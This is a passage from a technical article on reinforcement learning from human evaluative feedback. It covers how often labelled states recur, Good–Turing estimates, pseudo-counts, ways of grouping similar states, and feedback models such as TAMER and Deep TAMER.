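| Q*bert | about 60% | 30 possible |
| Ms. Pac-Man | about 50% | 30 possible |
| Space Invaders | about 45% | 30 possible |
| Frostbite | about 10% | 30 possible |
| River Raid | about 10% | 30 possible |
| Labyrinth (three levels) | under 0.1% | random position and direction |

The five Atari games and Labyrinth, a first-person, three-dimensional maze, all supplied grey images of 84 × 84 pixels, or 7,056 numbers per state. States still recurred often in the Atari games, so high dimensionality alone does not make a table useless. None of these environments had any randomness after the start of an episode, but Labyrinth's random starting positions and richer images were enough to make exact matches almost disappear.

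The Atari figures probably overstate how often an agent would return to a labelled state. The agent repeated its most successful past actions and acted at random on only 0.5% of steps, so a more exploratory learner would return less often. It also stored all of its experience, whereas a trainer labels only part of an agent's experience. If every matching pair in Ms. Pac-Man had occurred just once before, and the trainer had labelled one step in 25, only 2% of the agent's moves (0.5 × 0.04) would match a labelled pair.

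Results from continuous tasks fit the theory. Liang and Cruz counted an average of 18, 1, 0 and 0 reuses of exactly matching advice in four such tasks. Hu, Ye and colleagues (2021) write in *Generalizable Episodic Memory for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent in a continuous domain never visits a state twice. Research on episodic memory has largely stopped relying on exact matches. *Learning From Failures* (2026) describes the approach as retrieving similar experiences and names efficient retrieval as the main remaining bottleneck.

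### Learning moves the agent away from its labels

Even if the states in a task can repeat, the agent's policy determines which ones do. Early in training, a Cart Pole agent often lets the pole lean far to one side, so the trainer gives many of the labels there. Once the agent improves, it keeps the pole within a degree or two of upright and rarely needs advice about a ten-degree lean. Its new mistakes happen in states that the trainer may never have labelled.

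The trainer may also have stopped labelling by then. Cederborg and colleagues cite earlier research in which people stopped praising an agent once it seemed to have learned the task. They also note that a winning policy can avoid large parts of the state space. Their simulated trainer had learned from its own games, so it could not evaluate moves that had not occurred in them.

Any estimate of how often labels will be reused can become outdated as the agent's policy improves. An agent that returned to 30% of its labelled states in the first hour may return to far fewer in the tenth.

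### Estimating the chance that the next state is new

In statistics, the missing mass is the total probability of everything that has not yet appeared in a sample. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) gives an example with four possible symbols, a, b, c and d. If the sample is b, c, b, the missing mass is the probability of a plus the probability of d. Those probabilities are unknown because neither symbol has appeared.

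Alan Turing and Irving J. Good worked on this problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts. Their solution, the Good–Turing estimate, is the share of observations that have occurred exactly once:

$$\hat{M} = \frac{\Phi_1}{n}$$

Here n is the number of observations and Φ₁ is the number of distinct items that appear exactly once. In the sample b, c, b, only c appears once, so the estimated chance that the next symbol is new is 1/3.

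*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) explains why this works. If one observation is left out of the sample and the same item doesn't appear in the rest, that observation would have been new to the others. Leaving out each of the n observations in turn simulates n draws of a "next" item, and only items that occurred once come out as new.

The same calculation works for labels. In the grid example, the trainer gave four labels to moving east from (1, 1), one to moving west from there, and two to moving north from (2, 1). Only one of the seven labels is on a pair with no other label, so the estimated chance that the next label falls on an empty entry is 1/7, or 14%. The share of entries that are empty is much higher, at 97%, but empty entries matter to the agent only as often as it meets them. If the trainer had labelled seven moves in Cart Pole, all seven would almost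 certainly be in different states, and the estimate would be 7/7, or 100%.

An estimate from seven labels is very rough. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that, for large samples of n independent observations, the worst-case mean squared error is between 0.608/n and 0.618/n. With 1,000 observations, the typical error is therefore at most about 2.5 percentage points.

But each of an agent's states depends on the one before it, which can make the Good–Turing estimate far too low. Pananjady and colleagues give the example of a process that usually stays where it is and occasionally jumps to a random state. Suppose there are 100,000 equally likely states and the process jumps on 10% of its steps. After 1,000 steps, it has seen about 100 states, so the missing mass is about 99.9%. But most of those states occurred several times in a row, so few occurred exactly once, and the estimate is at most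 10% on average. A game character that often stands still would produce a similar underestimate, and a designer might conclude that a feedback table had covered nearly everything.

Pananjady and colleagues correct this by leaving out each observation together with a window of its neighbours. The window has to be long enough that observations outside it depend little on the one left out. A state then counts as repeated only if the agent left and came back. The mixing time measures how long the process takes to become nearly independent of where it started. They proved that the mean squared error of this version shrinks roughly in proportion to the mixing time divided by n, regardless of the number of possible states.

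A designer could run this check on a log of an unaided agent's states before asking anyone for feedback. If nearly every state in the log is new, a table will waste most of the trainer's labels. The result holds only for a fixed policy, so the designer would have to repeat the check as the agent learned.

### The same problem with visit counts

Researchers who study exploration ran into the same problem with tables of visit counts. In count-based exploration, the agent counts its visits, N(s), to each state and receives a bonus for going where it has rarely been, typically proportional to 1/√N(s). The method has strong theoretical guarantees in small tasks. But *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) points out that in large tasks the count is almost always zero. Every new state then looks equally novel, so the count can't help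 the agent choose between them, just as an empty feedback table can't help it choose between actions.

Their solution is the pseudo-count, which estimates how familiar a state is even if the agent has never been there. It needs a density model, a learned function that assigns a probability to each state based on the states seen so far. Let ρ be the probability that the model gives a state before the agent sees it, and ρ′ the probability after the model has learned from seeing it once. If these came from ordinary counting, with N̂ visits to this state out of n̂ in total, they would be

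$$\rho = \frac{\hat{N}}{\hat{n}}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{\hat{N}+1}{\hat{n}+1}$$

Solving the two equations for N̂ gives

$$\hat{N} = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

Suppose a new screen looks much like earlier ones, so the model gives it a probability of 0.01. After one observation, the probability rises to 0.0149. The pseudo-count is then about 2, so the agent treats the screen as if it had already seen it twice. If the model counted only exact matches, the initial probability would be 0, and so would the pseudo-count.

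Bellemare and colleagues tested this on Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the other side was almost zero the first time and rose with further crossings, even though the cars were in different positions. But the pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the real counts, and that fraction differed between common and rare events, so pseudo-counts are better for ranking states by familiarity than for measuring familiarity exactly.

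On Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very sparse rewards, most earlier agents had scored close to zero. With the bonus, an agent learned to pass through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level within 50 million frames. The method depends on the properties of its density model. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) requires, among other things, that training on a state never lower the probability the model assigns to it, and that the model learn more slowly over time.

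In *#Exploration* (2016), Tang, Houthooft and colleagues used a simpler fix. They converted each state into a short code that similar states tend to share, then counted how often each code appeared. On four continuous control tasks with sparse rewards, an agent given a bonus based on these counts reached the goal every time, while the same learner without the bonus failed completely. But when they computed the codes from raw pixels in Montezuma's Revenge, the agent still scored zero, so the result depends on which states the code treats as similar.

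Neither repair solves the feedback problem directly. Unlike a label, a visit count needs no human judgement, and the agent can collect millions without help. A density model that wrongly treats two states as similar may lead the agent to explore one of them too little, but a feedback method that makes the same mistake can apply a label where the opposite action is correct.

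## Does grouping similar states rescue the table?

Grouping similar states makes the table workable in tasks with a few measurements. In larger tasks, it works only with a good idea of which states call for the same action. That knowledge can come from the designer, the trainer or an agent that has already learned the task, but each source has a drawback.

### A grid over the state space

The simplest way to group states is to divide each measurement into ranges, called bins, and treat all states in the same combination of bins as one cell. A label for one state then fills the table entry for its whole cell. An agent in a continuous task almost never returns to exactly the same state, but it may return to the same cell many times.

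Bignold and colleagues used such a grid for Mountain Car, dividing the car's position and velocity into 20 bins each, which gave 400 cells. If an agent stored its advice, the simulated trainer advised it at most once per cell. With advice that was right 95% of the time, this agent learned the task almost immediately and needed an average of 255 pieces of advice. An agent that discarded each piece after one use learned more slowly and needed 134,590 pieces.

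An agent that stores advice also stores the mistakes in it. An agent that always followed its stored advice eventually got stuck, because the wrong entries added up until the car could no longer build momentum. Making the agent rely less on its memory with each episode prevented this. But when only 47% of the advice was right, an agent did better by discarding the advice than by storing it.

Cart Pole has four measurements and two actions, so a grid grows faster:

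| Bins per measurement | Cells | Table entries | Width of an angle bin | Time to label each entry once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 32 | 12° | half a minute |
| 5 | 625 | 1,250 | 4.8° | 19 minutes |
| 10 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 2.4° | 5 hours |
| 20 | 160,000 | 320,000 | 1.2° | 80 hours |

The times are calculated at 4,000 labels an hour, the rate in the Bowling experiment, assuming no entry is labeled twice. A determined trainer could therefore fill much of a ten-bin grid in a working day. The ant, a simulated four-legged robot, has 105 numbers in its state, so even two bins per number give 2¹⁰⁵, or about 4 × 10³¹, cells. An agent that took a billion steps could visit at most one in 4 × 10²² of them, and the grid would still only distinguish "low" from "high" for each measurement.

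### How many cells does a given accuracy take?

The number of cells depends on how quickly the right feedback changes from one state to the next. Let f(s) be the ideal feedback on one action in state s, from 0 for clearly wrong to 1 for clearly right. The feedback satisfies a Lipschitz condition if some constant K limits its rate of change:

$$|f(s) - f(s')| \le K \cdot \text{distance}(s, s')$$

Rescale every measurement to run from 0 to 1, and let the distance between two states be the largest difference in any one measurement. If the table holds the correct value for the centre of a cell of width w, the error elsewhere in the cell is at most Kw/2. Keeping the error below ε then takes cells of width 2ε/K. In d dimensions, the number of cells is

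$$\left(\frac{K}{2\varepsilon}\right)^d$$

which is on the order of (K/ε)^d. With K = 2 and ε = 0.1, this comes to ten bins per measurement, or 10,000 cells for the cart and pole. Halving the error multiplies the number of cells by 2^d, which is 16 for the cart and pole and 4 × 10³¹ for the ant.

A strict right-or-wrong judgement violates the condition for every K, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the border where the best push changes direction. However fine the grid, some cells on that border will contain states that need opposite pushes.

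Even a cleverer method than a grid faces this growth if it assumes only smoothness. *Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP* (2022) quotes a theorem about how many candidate functions are needed so that every function satisfying the smoothness condition is within ε of at least one of them. The logarithm of that number is of order (K/ε)^d. A yes-or-no label isn't guaranteed to rule out more than half of the remaining candidates, so in the worst case the trainer has to give on the order of (K/ε)^d labels.

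Learning from rewards has the same limit. In *Q-learning with Nearest Neighbors*, Shah and Xie (2018) covered a continuous state space with a finite set of points so that every state was close to at least one of them. They proved that in a d-dimensional state space, any method needs on the order of 1/ε^(d+2) samples to estimate the optimal Q-values to within ε. This corresponds to about 1/ε^d regions with 1/ε² noisy samples in each. Their own algorithm needed slightly more samples. Zhao and Lai (2023) eliminated this excess in *Minimax Optimal Q Learning with Nearest Neighbors*, but the number of samples their algorithm needs still grows exponentially with d.

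Shah and Xie also point out that an agent must visit a state or its neighbours to learn about it, and getting there can take a very long time even if there are few states. In their example, the states form a chain, and at every step the agent has a 50% chance of returning to the start, whatever action it takes. If the chain has 30 states, reaching the last one takes about a billion steps on average. A trainer watching this agent would almost never get to label the far end.

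These bounds describe the worst case, and real tasks are often easier. *Zooming for Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces* (2020) notes that in many applications, the states probably lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the raw measurements. For instance, the ant's joints move together when it walks. If its useful states varied in only five independent ways, dividing each into ten steps would give 100,000 groups.

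But a grid over the raw measurements will usually put two nearly identical states in different cells. Suppose each of the 105 measurements changes by 5% of a bin's width. Each one has a 95% chance of staying in its bin, but if these chances are independent, the probability that all 105 stay in theirs is only 0.95¹⁰⁵, or about 0.5%.

A table can also save cells by using a fine grid only in the regions that matter for good play. *Adaptive Discretization in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that the exponent for such a grid is still at least the dimension of the state space minus one. Every state has a best action, so the regions that matter span the whole state space, and the savings come mostly from ignoring bad actions. In *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues conclude that large or continuous spaces call for a function with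 shared parameters instead of a table.

### Small cells stay empty, and large cells merge different states

Cells that are too small leave the table's original problem unsolved, because the agent keeps entering cells that nobody has labelled. But a cell that is too large includes states that need different actions. With five bins for the pole's angle, the middle bin runs from −2.4 to 2.4 degrees. A trained agent keeps the pole within a degree or two of upright, so it spends nearly all its time in that bin, whether the pole is leaning left or right.

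More labels do not solve this problem. Suppose pushing right is the best action on 60% of the agent's visits to a cell and wrong on the other 40%. After 100 such pushes, a trainer who never makes a mistake has given 60 "right" labels and 40 "wrong" ones, a difference of +20. Advise with C = 0.8 then puts the odds that pushing right is optimal at 4²⁰ to 1, or about a trillion to 1, whereas a single label would have left the agent uncertain. The agent will push right throughout the cell and be wrong on 40% of its visits.

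Economists face a similar error when they merge states to infer people's preferences from their choices. *A Data-Driven State Aggregation Approach for Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2023) explains that this error remains even with unlimited data.

A designer can try several cell sizes in a low-dimensional task and find a reasonable compromise, but a high-dimensional task may not have one, because even the coarsest grid has too many cells. The designer then has to group states by something other than their raw measurements.

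### Similarity supplied by the designer

Instead of drawing sharp borders, a designer can write a function that says how similar two state-action pairs are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for equivalent. Rosenfeld, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning*, tested how well people can write such functions. Their method spreads each Q-learning correction to similar pairs in the table:

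$$Q(\tilde{s},\tilde{a}) \leftarrow Q(\tilde{s},\tilde{a}) + \alpha\,\sigma(s,a,\tilde{s},\tilde{a})\,\delta$$

Here δ is the difference between the new and old estimates for the pair (s, a) that the agent has just tried, and σ is that pair's similarity to another pair. If σ = 0.5, the other pair receives half of the correction.

The participants' functions mostly used one of three ideas. Some treated states as similar if their descriptions were close, for example if both players in a soccer game moved one cell down. Others used symmetry, so that what the agent learned from a move in the top half of the pitch also applied to the mirrored move in the bottom half. Others linked actions with the same effect, such as walking right and running right in a Mario game.

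The study had 48 computer science students and three experts. The students had 45 minutes per method, and 16 of them worked on each game:

| Game | State-action pairs | Similarity functions that improved average performance during training |
|---|---|---|
| Simple soccer | about 41,000 | 12 of 16 |
| Pursuit (two predators chase a prey) | about 46 million | 14 of 16 |
| Mario | over 100 billion | few; 13 of 16 were flawed |

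The students also tried merging states into hard groups, which allows a direct comparison with graded similarity. In soccer, agents with similarity functions won 68% of their games during training, the unaided learner won 61%, and agents with merged states won 43%. Only 3 of the 16 students merged states in a way that beat the unaided learner. A graded function probably does less damage when the designer wrongly treats two states as similar, because each state still keeps its own entry.

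Bad similarity functions could still do serious harm. Across all the methods in Pursuit, the flawed agents performed between 4 and 120 times worse than the unaided learner. Rosenfeld and colleagues blame the time limit for the poor results in Mario, where a single test run took up to half a minute, but an expert who spent about two and a half hours on Mario wrote a useful function. Students in Pursuit also found similarity functions more mentally demanding than a simple extra reward for approaching the prey, and the extra reward worked much better. Catching the prey took an average of 144 turns during training with no help, 110 with similarity functions, 45 with the extra reward and 37 with both.

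This experiment spread Q-values rather than human labels, but a feedback table could use the same function. If a label counted half as much in a similar state, it would multiply the odds there by the square root of C/(1 − C). For C = 0.8, a "right" label would raise the probability in the similar state from 0.5 to 0.67. The designer would have to know in advance where the trainer's opinion carries over and express this in code. That is feasible for a soccer pitch with visible symmetries but much harder for camera images.

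### Rules stated by the trainer

Trainers often know why they recommend an action, but a table doesn't record the reason. Bignold and colleagues let the trainer state it as a rule, such as "if there is an obstacle on the left, turn right". The agent then applies the advice in every state that meets the condition.

Rules can conflict, so the agent uses ripple-down rules to arrange them in a decision tree. Before acting, it shows the trainer the current state and the action it intends to take. If the trainer disagrees, the agent also shows the earlier state that prompted the advice it was about to follow. The trainer recommends a different action and names a condition that distinguishes the two states. The agent adds this new advice as an exception at the right place in the tree, so the trainer doesn't need to understand the whole set of rules.

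For Mountain Car, two rules cover the whole task: accelerate right if the car is moving right, and otherwise accelerate left. They apply to any velocity, including values that the car has never had before. Bignold and colleagues compared simulated trainers who gave rules with trainers who had the same knowledge but gave advice one state at a time:

| What the trainer knew | Pieces of advice, one state at a time | Rules |
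|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: the whole track | 254 | 2 |
| Mountain Car: the left slope | 227 | 3 |
| Mountain Car: the lower half of the left slope | 139 | 3 |
| Mountain Car: the valley floor | 45 | 3 |
| Self-driving car: how to avoid obstacles | 232 | 2 |

The agents performed about equally well with either form of advice. In Mountain Car, the agents given state-by-state advice already had the 400-cell grid, so the rules saved 93% to 99% of the interactions even compared with a table that grouped states. In the self-driving task, the rules avoided collisions but ignored speed, and both kinds of advice still helped the agent collect more reward than it did alone.

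Good rules don't help much if they cover too few states. When the trainer knew only the valley floor, agents given either kind of advice ended up worse than the unaided learner. Bignold and colleagues think these agents kept following the advice for too long.

The interaction counts also understate the effort of giving rules. Bignold and colleagues did not measure how long people take to write a rule, but they expect it to take more time and thought than recommending one action. The simulated trainers started with a complete and consistent set of rules, which a person would have to work out. Someone who can balance a pole by feel may not be able to say at what angle and speed they would change direction. Rules also need measurements that people can name, such as "obstacle on the left". A trainer can't write a useful condition about a single pixel, so the system would first have to recognise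 the obstacle.

### Clusters found by k-means

A computer can also form the groups itself, without asking the designer or the trainer. Nguyen, Cruz and Dazeley (2021), in *A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments*, did this with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. It starts with k centres, assigns each state to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its states, and repeats these steps until the groups settle. The aim is to make the total squared distance between the states and their centres as small as possible:

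$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert s_i - \mu_{c(i)} \rVert^2$$

Here μ_c(i) is the centre of the cluster that contains state sᵢ. When the trainer recommends an action, the agent stores it with the cluster instead of with the exact state. On a later step without advice, the agent finds the cluster of its current state and may repeat the stored action.

The designer has to choose k. The total distance always shrinks as k grows, so Nguyen and colleagues plotted it for k from 1 to 9 and picked the bend in the curve, after which extra clusters reduce the distance only slightly. With 50,000 sampled states for each task, this "elbow method" gave three clusters for the cart and pole and four for a simulated household robot that received colour images taken from above.

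With three clusters, the memory for the cart and pole has only three entries. Each entry holds one of two actions, so the memory can represent only 2³ = 8 policies. The formula also doesn't include actions, so a compact cluster can contain states that need opposite pushes. The units make this more likely. The cart's position runs from −2.4 to 2.4, but the pole's angle, which the simulator measures in radians, runs only from about −0.21 to 0.21. Without rescaling, a difference across the full range of positions adds about 130 times as much to the squared distance as one across the full range of angles, so the clusters would depend little on the pole's angle, which matters most for balancing.

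Nguyen and colleagues tested the method with three simulated advisors. The "optimistic" one gave correct advice on every step, so the agent never needed its memory. The "pessimistic" one advised on 24% of steps and was right 47% of the time. With this advisor, agents failed to solve the cart-and-pole task with or without the memory and did worse than the unaided learner. Only the "realistic" advisor, which advised on 47% of steps and was right 95% of the time, therefore provides an informative test.

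In the published version, *Towards a Broad-Persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments* (2023), the cart-and-pole agent averaged a reward of 183.65 with the memory and 178.9 without it, a gain of less than 3%, though with the memory it also settled on a good policy about 100 episodes earlier. The memory raised the robot's average reward from 451 to 616, or by 37%. It did not reduce the advisor's work, because the advisor gave advice at the same rate in both conditions.

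These gains may not come from recognising similar states. The chance of reusing advice started at 80% and fell by 5% per step. If this means five percentage points, the agent stopped using a piece of advice after 16 steps. The advisor also spoke on almost every second step, so the latest advice was usually very recent. An agent that repeated its last advice might have done as well, but the experiments didn't include one. In the 2021 version, Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the number of clusters is "quite small" and that this is why the agent remembers advice for only a few steps. With so few clusters, they expect a longer memory to produce many wrong suggestions.

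### Retrieval by learned similarity

In 2026, Liang and Cruz replaced k-means with a neural network that learns which situations call for similar actions. They objected that four clusters are very few for images with 12,288 numbers, and that distances between raw states become less informative in high dimensions.

Liang and Cruz start with a teacher, an agent that has already learned the task. The teacher acts in the simulator, and an encoder network turns each sequence of its 16 most recent states into a list of numbers called a latent representation. A second, smaller network uses this list to predict the teacher's action. They train the two networks together, so the encoder has to keep the information that determines the action and can drop the rest. They then discard the smaller network and freeze the encoder.

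When the new agent receives advice, it takes the recommended action and stores it with the current latent representation. On a step without advice, it searches this memory by cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two lists z₁ and z₂:

$$\cos(z_1,z_2) = \frac{z_1 \cdot z_2}{\lVert z_1 \rVert\,\lVert z_2 \rVert}$$

For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. They would count as similar in Cart Pole, where the threshold was 0.95, but not in the ant task, where it was 0.97.

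The agent takes the five most similar memories from those above the threshold. In Cart Pole, it selects an action only if at least three of the five memories contain that action. In tasks with continuous actions, it averages the five stored actions but uses the result only if they are close enough to each other. Even then, it follows the retrieved advice only with a probability that starts at 80% and falls more slowly than in the k-means method.

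Liang and Cruz tested this on four tasks with nine random seeds (repeated runs with different random numbers). These were Cart Pole, a similar pendulum task with a continuous force, the ant, and a version of the ant that hides two of its velocity readings. The simulated advisor spoke on half of the steps and was always right. They tried two types of encoder, called LSTM and Mamba. The elbow method gave between two and four clusters for the k-means agent they used for comparison:

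| Average number of times the agent reused advice | Cart Pole | Inverted Pendulum | Ant | Ant with hidden velocities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| k-means | 6,032 | 5,892 | 141,952 | 73,990 |
| LSTM encoder | 28,025 | 16,553 | 119,721 | 63,288 |
| Mamba encoder | 27,737 | 17,813 | 127,132 | 99,505 |
| *Number of k-means clusters* | *3* | *4* | *2* | *4* |

Grouping solves the problem of missing entries, since entries that were almost never reused are now reused thousands of times in every task. The agents with encoders also learned fastest early in training, and the improvement was greatest for the ant with hidden velocities. A history of 16 states may have helped there, because the agent can infer its speed from how its position changes.

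However, the number of reuses does not measure how good the advice is. In the ant task, the agent reused advice more with two clusters than with either encoder, but it learned less early on. If all states were in a single cluster, the agent could reuse advice at every step, but the advice would not depend on its situation. The ant controls eight joint torques, and two clusters can't capture how these should change as it walks.

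The encoder's groups fit the teacher's actions much better. Liang and Cruz measured the rank correlation between how similar two latent representations were and how far apart the teacher's actions were. The correlation was between −0.82 and −0.99 in all four tasks, so more similar representations nearly always went with more similar actions.

The early advantage didn't last in the pendulum task, where the agents with encoders earned less later in training. Liang and Cruz attribute this to averaging unsuitable advice. Suppose three stored actions push right with a force of 0.4 and two push left with the same force. These are close enough to pass the consistency check, but their average is a push of only 0.08, when the pendulum may need a clear correction in one direction. In Cart Pole, the same split would have produced a full push to the right, because advice there is combined by vote.

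Performance also depends on the thresholds. In the ant task, a lower similarity threshold produced more reuse and faster early learning, but later it stopped the agent from settling on a good policy. Tightening the consistency threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 sharply reduced reuse and gave worse results. Liang and Cruz expect that designers will need to tune both thresholds for each task. Encoders with the same design and training also varied in how well they retrieved advice. When only 90% of the advice was right, agents with encoders were as sensitive to the errors as agents without them, because measuring similarity doesn't check whether the stored advice was correct.

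The comparison with k-means is also not entirely fair, because the encoder had learned from the teacher's actions before the experiment, while k-means used only states. Liang and Cruz acknowledge that the improvement may come partly from this extra supervision. The small network they discarded could already predict the teacher's action in a new state, so it could have advised the agent directly. Testing it as an advisor would show how much the memory adds.

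This method would also be hard to use with a human trainer because it needs many examples of skilled play. If an agent can already produce them, there is little reason to train another. A person could provide the demonstrations instead, but would then have to be able to do the task, which evaluative feedback was supposed to make unnecessary. The advisor also gave feedback on half of all steps, while people in the Bowling experiment gave one signal every 25 steps.

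### Advice in words

Language is another way to group states, because people use the same words for situations that look different. In *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language*, Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl (2017) trained a translation network to match sentences such as "I am dodging the obstacle that is coming up beside me" with states and actions in Frogger. In a new state, the agent finds the sentence that fits best and uses the network to estimate how suitable each action is. It then multiplies these estimates by its own policy, as Advise does.

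On three Frogger maps that were not used to train the network, these agents learned faster than an unaided learner and also beat agents that had the same examples of play without the sentences. But a computer had written the sentences using a grammar based on human descriptions, and the network's input was only the 3 × 3 block of squares around the frog, which makes situations on different maps look alike. Harrison and colleagues expect continuous tasks to be much harder, because it is less clear which states a sentence describes.

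In *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance*, Tasrin, Al Nahian and colleagues (2021) used 1,935 human-written explanations and a version of Frogger in which the agent sees the screen as an image. One network writes advice for the current image, and another uses the image and the advice to score the actions. The agent gives these scores less weight as training goes on and ignores them after about 6,000 episodes.

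This agent quickly learned a reasonable policy, while an unaided agent struggled to reach the goal for the first 3,000 episodes. When the only rewards were for reaching the goal and dying, the unaided agent learned to stand still, and advice still helped. But the advice networks had learned from both explanations and examples of which action to take, and the unaided agent had neither. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the benefit came from the explanations and how much from the examples.

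## How can a model predict feedback for states that nobody has judged?

An agent can use its trainer's labels to fit a feedback model, a function that predicts what the trainer would say about any action in any state. The function has a limited number of adjustable weights, and the number of labels it needs depends on how many weights it has, not how many states there are. Knox and Stone (2008) described such an agent in *TAMER*, five years before Griffith and colleagues published Advise, their table-based method. The hard part is choosing a function that generalises correctly, and the simplest choice fails on screen images.

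### From table entries to weights

The simplest feedback model is linear. The designer describes each state by k numbers, called features. To predict the feedback on an action, the model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\hat{H}(s,a) = w_{a,1}\,f_1(s) + \dots + w_{a,k}\,f_k(s)$$

Each action has its own k weights. For Cart Pole, the four measurements and a constant give five weights per action, or ten in all, compared with 20,000 entries in the grid with ten bins per measurement.

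Take just two features, the pole's lean and its angular velocity, both scaled so that −1 means far (or fast) to the left and 1 means far (or fast) to the right. The weights for "push right" start at zero, so the model predicts 0 everywhere. In state A, the pole leans right and is falling further right, so both features are 0.5. The agent pushes right and the trainer says "right", which counts as +1. With a learning rate of 0.5, each weight rises by 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25. The table shows how this label and two later ones change the predictions for "push right":

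| State | Lean | Velocity | Trainer's label | Prediction after one step on A's label | Exact fit to A and B | Best fit to A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.36 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −0.41 |
| C | 0.8 | −0.2 | +1 | 0.15 | −0.4 | 0.41 |
| D | −0.5 | −0.5 | none | −0.25 | −1 | −1.36 |

As in the earlier single-parameter example, the label on A also changes the predictions for other states, including D, which never gets a label.

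Two labels are enough to determine both weights. The labels on A and B give the equations 0.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 1 and 0.5w₁ − 0.5w₂ = −1, so w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 2. The model can now predict feedback for every state, but it ignores the lean because w₁ is 0. In C, where the pole leans far to the right and is coming back slowly, it predicts disapproval of a push that is probably correct. Adding a label on C corrects this error. No pair of weights matches all three labels exactly, but the pair with the smallest total squared error, about 0.95 and 1.76, gets every sign in the table right.

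In general, k labels determine k weights if the labelled states are different enough. Further labels on any states average out the trainer's mistakes.

### TAMER in Tetris and Mountain Car

TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", fits a feedback model and takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. It does not use the task's own rewards. It maximizes only the next piece of feedback, on the assumption that the trainer has already considered where each action leads.

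Knox and Stone tested a linear model of human feedback on Tetris. The board has 10 × 20 cells, each full or empty, which gives about 2²⁰⁰, or 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, arrangements. The model described a board by 22 features, such as the height of each column and the number of holes. It predicted the feedback for a move from the change the move would make to these features, so a single set of 22 weights covered every move.

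Nine people trained agents, four of them without any background in computer science. The other methods in the comparison learned from the game's score alone:

| Method | Lines cleared in game 3 | Best average | Games needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
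| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

TAMER learned far faster than the other methods, but its best result was thousands of times lower than that of the strongest ones. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. Knox and Stone suspect that the constant learning rate limited the agent. They also suggest that the 22 features may be enough to describe an excellent policy but not a person's feedback.

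A year later, Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, named generalising to unseen states as one aim of the design and added a test on Mountain Car, whose state is continuous. Each feature was largest at one point of the state space and shrank with distance from it, so a label mainly affected predictions for nearby states. The car started each episode in a random place. Nineteen people trained agents for 20 episodes at a time. In the first five episodes, these agents did better on average than a well-tuned reinforcement learner with the same features, but the reinforcement learner then caught up.

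### Deep TAMER and screen images

In Tetris, the designer knew which 22 numbers mattered, but an agent that sees only the screen isn't given the relevant numbers. The Bowling agent of Warnell and colleagues received the two most recent greyscale images, each 160 × 160 pixels, or 51,200 numbers in total. Deep TAMER therefore uses a neural network as its feedback model.

The game also ran at about 20 steps per second, too fast for anyone to label a single step. Deep TAMER deals with this by spreading each signal over the preceding seconds. Suppose that the agent was in state s and took action a between times t₁ and t₂, and that the trainer gave a signal of size h at time t. The network's error on this step is

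$$\ell = c\,\big[\hat{H}(s,a) - h\big]^2, \qquad c = \int_{t-t_2}^{t-t_1} p(x)\,dx$$

Here p(x) is the assumed probability density of the trainer's reaction time, so c is the probability that the trainer was reacting to this particular step. Warnell and colleagues treated every delay between 0.2 and 4 seconds as equally likely. A signal then applies to 3.8 × 20 = 76 steps, each with a weight of 0.05/3.8, or about 0.013. The trainer can't have meant all 76, so the network needs many signals to distinguish the steps the trainer meant from the others.

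In a small comparison, agents did worse when Warnell and colleagues assumed shorter feedback delays, averaging about half a second. Trainers often waited two to four seconds to see how many pins fell, so the shorter delays gave too little credit to the throw.

A network with tens of thousands of inputs would normally need far more labels than a person can give. Warnell and colleagues reduced the number needed by training part of the network without human feedback. They let an agent play at random in a simulator and used the recorded screens to train an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses each input and a decoder is trained to reconstruct it from the compressed version. The encoder reduced each input from 51,200 numbers to 100. They then discarded the decoder and froze the encoder's 76,035 parameters, so the human labels only had to train a small network on top.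 That network has two layers of 16 units, one output for each of the four actions, and just under 2,000 weights.

Deep TAMER also reuses feedback. It saves each signal in a replay buffer, together with the steps to which it might apply. Every ten steps, it retrains on a random sample of these examples. In 100 steps, the network learns about four times from new signals and ten times from saved ones.

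Each of the nine trainers practiced for ten minutes before the 15-minute session that counted. After seven minutes, the agents' average score was higher than the trainers' own, and after 15 minutes it was higher than a professional game tester's. Six of the nine agents outscored the person who had trained them. Two standard deep reinforcement learning methods learned nothing useful in the same time, and earlier work had found that they fail at Bowling even after 50 to 100 million steps.

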